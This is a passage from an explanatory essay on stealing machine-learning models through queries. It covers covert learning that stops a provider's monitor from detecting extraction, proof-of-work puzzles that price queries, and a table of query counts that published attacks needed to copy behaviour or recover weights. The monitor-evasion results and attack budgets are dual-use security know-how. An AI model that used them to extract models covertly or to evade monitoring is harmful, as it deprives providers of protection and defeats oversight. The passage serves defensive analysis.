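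Their definition has two conditions. First, the learner must, with high probability, produce a result almost as good as the best available in the class of functions it is considering. Second, the exchange must be private. An efficient program, called a simulator, must be able to imitate the whole exchange using only random examples of the function and no queries of its own. If no efficient observer can tell the imitation from the real exchange, then watching the exchange reveals nothing that random examples wouldn't. Cryptographers use the same kind of indistinguishability to show that a cipher protects its users, but here it protects the person making the queries.

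Canetti and Karchmer constructed covert learning methods for noisy parity functions and decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it. The methods are private only if learning parity with noise is hard. Canetti and Karchmer noted that a model's provider is in the same position as the laboratory, so an efficient monitor could not tell from the queries that such a learner was extracting the model.

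Karchmer later turned this into a limit on all monitors of the kind he had defined. If a strong form of the parity-with-noise assumption holds, no efficient monitor that meets even a basic form of completeness can protect every model that a decision tree of reasonable size can compute. The monitor would have to distinguish random queries from pseudorandom ones, which it can't do efficiently under that assumption. An attacker can therefore defeat the monitor under the same kind of assumption that was supposed to make it provably secure.

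The theorem doesn't show that anyone can covertly extract a trained neural network. The method for decision trees requires inputs made of uniformly random bits. Karchmer extended covert learning to some other distributions in which the bits are independent, but only for functions that depend on very few of the bits. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and a customer who sent an image classifier random noise would be conspicuous. Covert learning also hides the purpose of the queries but not their number, so a provider that could identify each customer could still limit how many queries each one makes.

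### Charging for queries in computing time

Dziedzic and colleagues propose making each customer solve a computational puzzle before receiving an answer. The puzzle takes many attempts to solve but only one step to check. The server chooses a string of characters, and the customer has to find another that, when appended to it, produces a hash beginning with k zero bits. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work. Bitcoin uses the same type of puzzle, known as proof of work.

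The difficulty of each puzzle depends on how much information the customer's queries have revealed so far. To estimate this, the provider trains a group of models on its own data and has them vote on each query. A query adds little to the customer's total when the models nearly all agree, because the answer then reveals little about the data, and it adds more when they are divided. In tests on four datasets and eight attacks, attackers' totals rose up to seven times as fast as those of honest users. The puzzles multiplied the computation attackers needed by up to 100, and the computation honest users needed by up to two, without making any answers less accurate.

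These are the largest increases in the tests, which simulated honest users with randomly chosen inputs of the kind the model was designed for. The researchers also considered attackers who knew about the defence. Such attackers have to choose queries that reveal a lot about the model but appear to reveal little, and the researchers found that these conflicting aims made the attacks less effective. But the attacks in their overview all copy the model's behaviour rather than extract its weights. The voting method estimates what the answers reveal about the training data, which may be a poor guide to what they reveal about the weights.

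Because the puzzles get harder as one user's total rises, the provider still has to know which accounts belong to the same person. An attacker with enough money can also buy computing time. If every query came with a one-second puzzle, the three million queries of the 2020 attack would take one processor 34 days, but a thousand processors could finish in 49 minutes. Harder puzzles would cost the attacker more, but they would also burden any honest customer who received one. One setting that Dziedzic and colleagues tested took up to 511 seconds. At that rate, the attack would need 48 years of processor time, and an honest customer would wait eight and a half minutes for an answer.

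Later proposals use other methods. *MISLEADER* trains a group of distilled models to answer honest customers accurately while being difficult to copy, so it does not have to recognize attackers by their unusual inputs. Anthropic does not list proof of work among its defences, and it is not one of the three immediate actions that the US agencies recommend.

### Budgets in published attacks and in companies

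The table compares query counts for some published attacks on image classifiers. The figures for copying behaviour come from an overview by Dziedzic and colleagues.

| What the attacker gets | Conditions | Queries | Time at 1,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of behaviour | Attacker has images for the same task | Under 10,000 | Under 10 minutes |
| Copy of behaviour | Attacker has other natural images | 1,000 to 50,000 | 1 to 50 minutes |
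| Copy of behaviour | Attacker has only artificial images | 2 to 20 million | 1.4 to 14 days |
| Weights of a network with one hidden layer | Exact scores | 3 million | 2 days |
| Most weights of a network with eight hidden layers | Exact scores | 297 million | 7 months |
| Most weights of a network with four hidden layers | Labels only | 5.3 billion | 10 years |

Attackers who already have suitable images need the fewest queries. Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot (2022) explain in a blog post that attackers can get more information from each query when they know more about the kind of data a model handles. This knowledge helps less with weight recovery, where most queries are used to measure the network's boundaries.

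Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry to check whether researchers' assumptions match companies' practices. They found that organizations generally either let people query a model and see its outputs or gave them no access. They concluded that research on model stealing often assumes an impractically large number of queries, but that companies still need defences because some attacks need few queries.

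A company that could hold each attacker to 10,000 queries would block all three weight-recovery attacks in the table, but not the methods of copying behaviour that need the fewest queries. Enforcing that limit might be feasible for a specialized model with a few known business customers. The survey is less useful to the provider of a public language model, because Grosse and colleagues looked for people who worked directly with models or data, and didn't send the questionnaire to those who said they only used systems such as ChatGPT. A public provider has to serve large numbers of customers it knows little about, and many of them have good reasons to send more than 10,000 queries.
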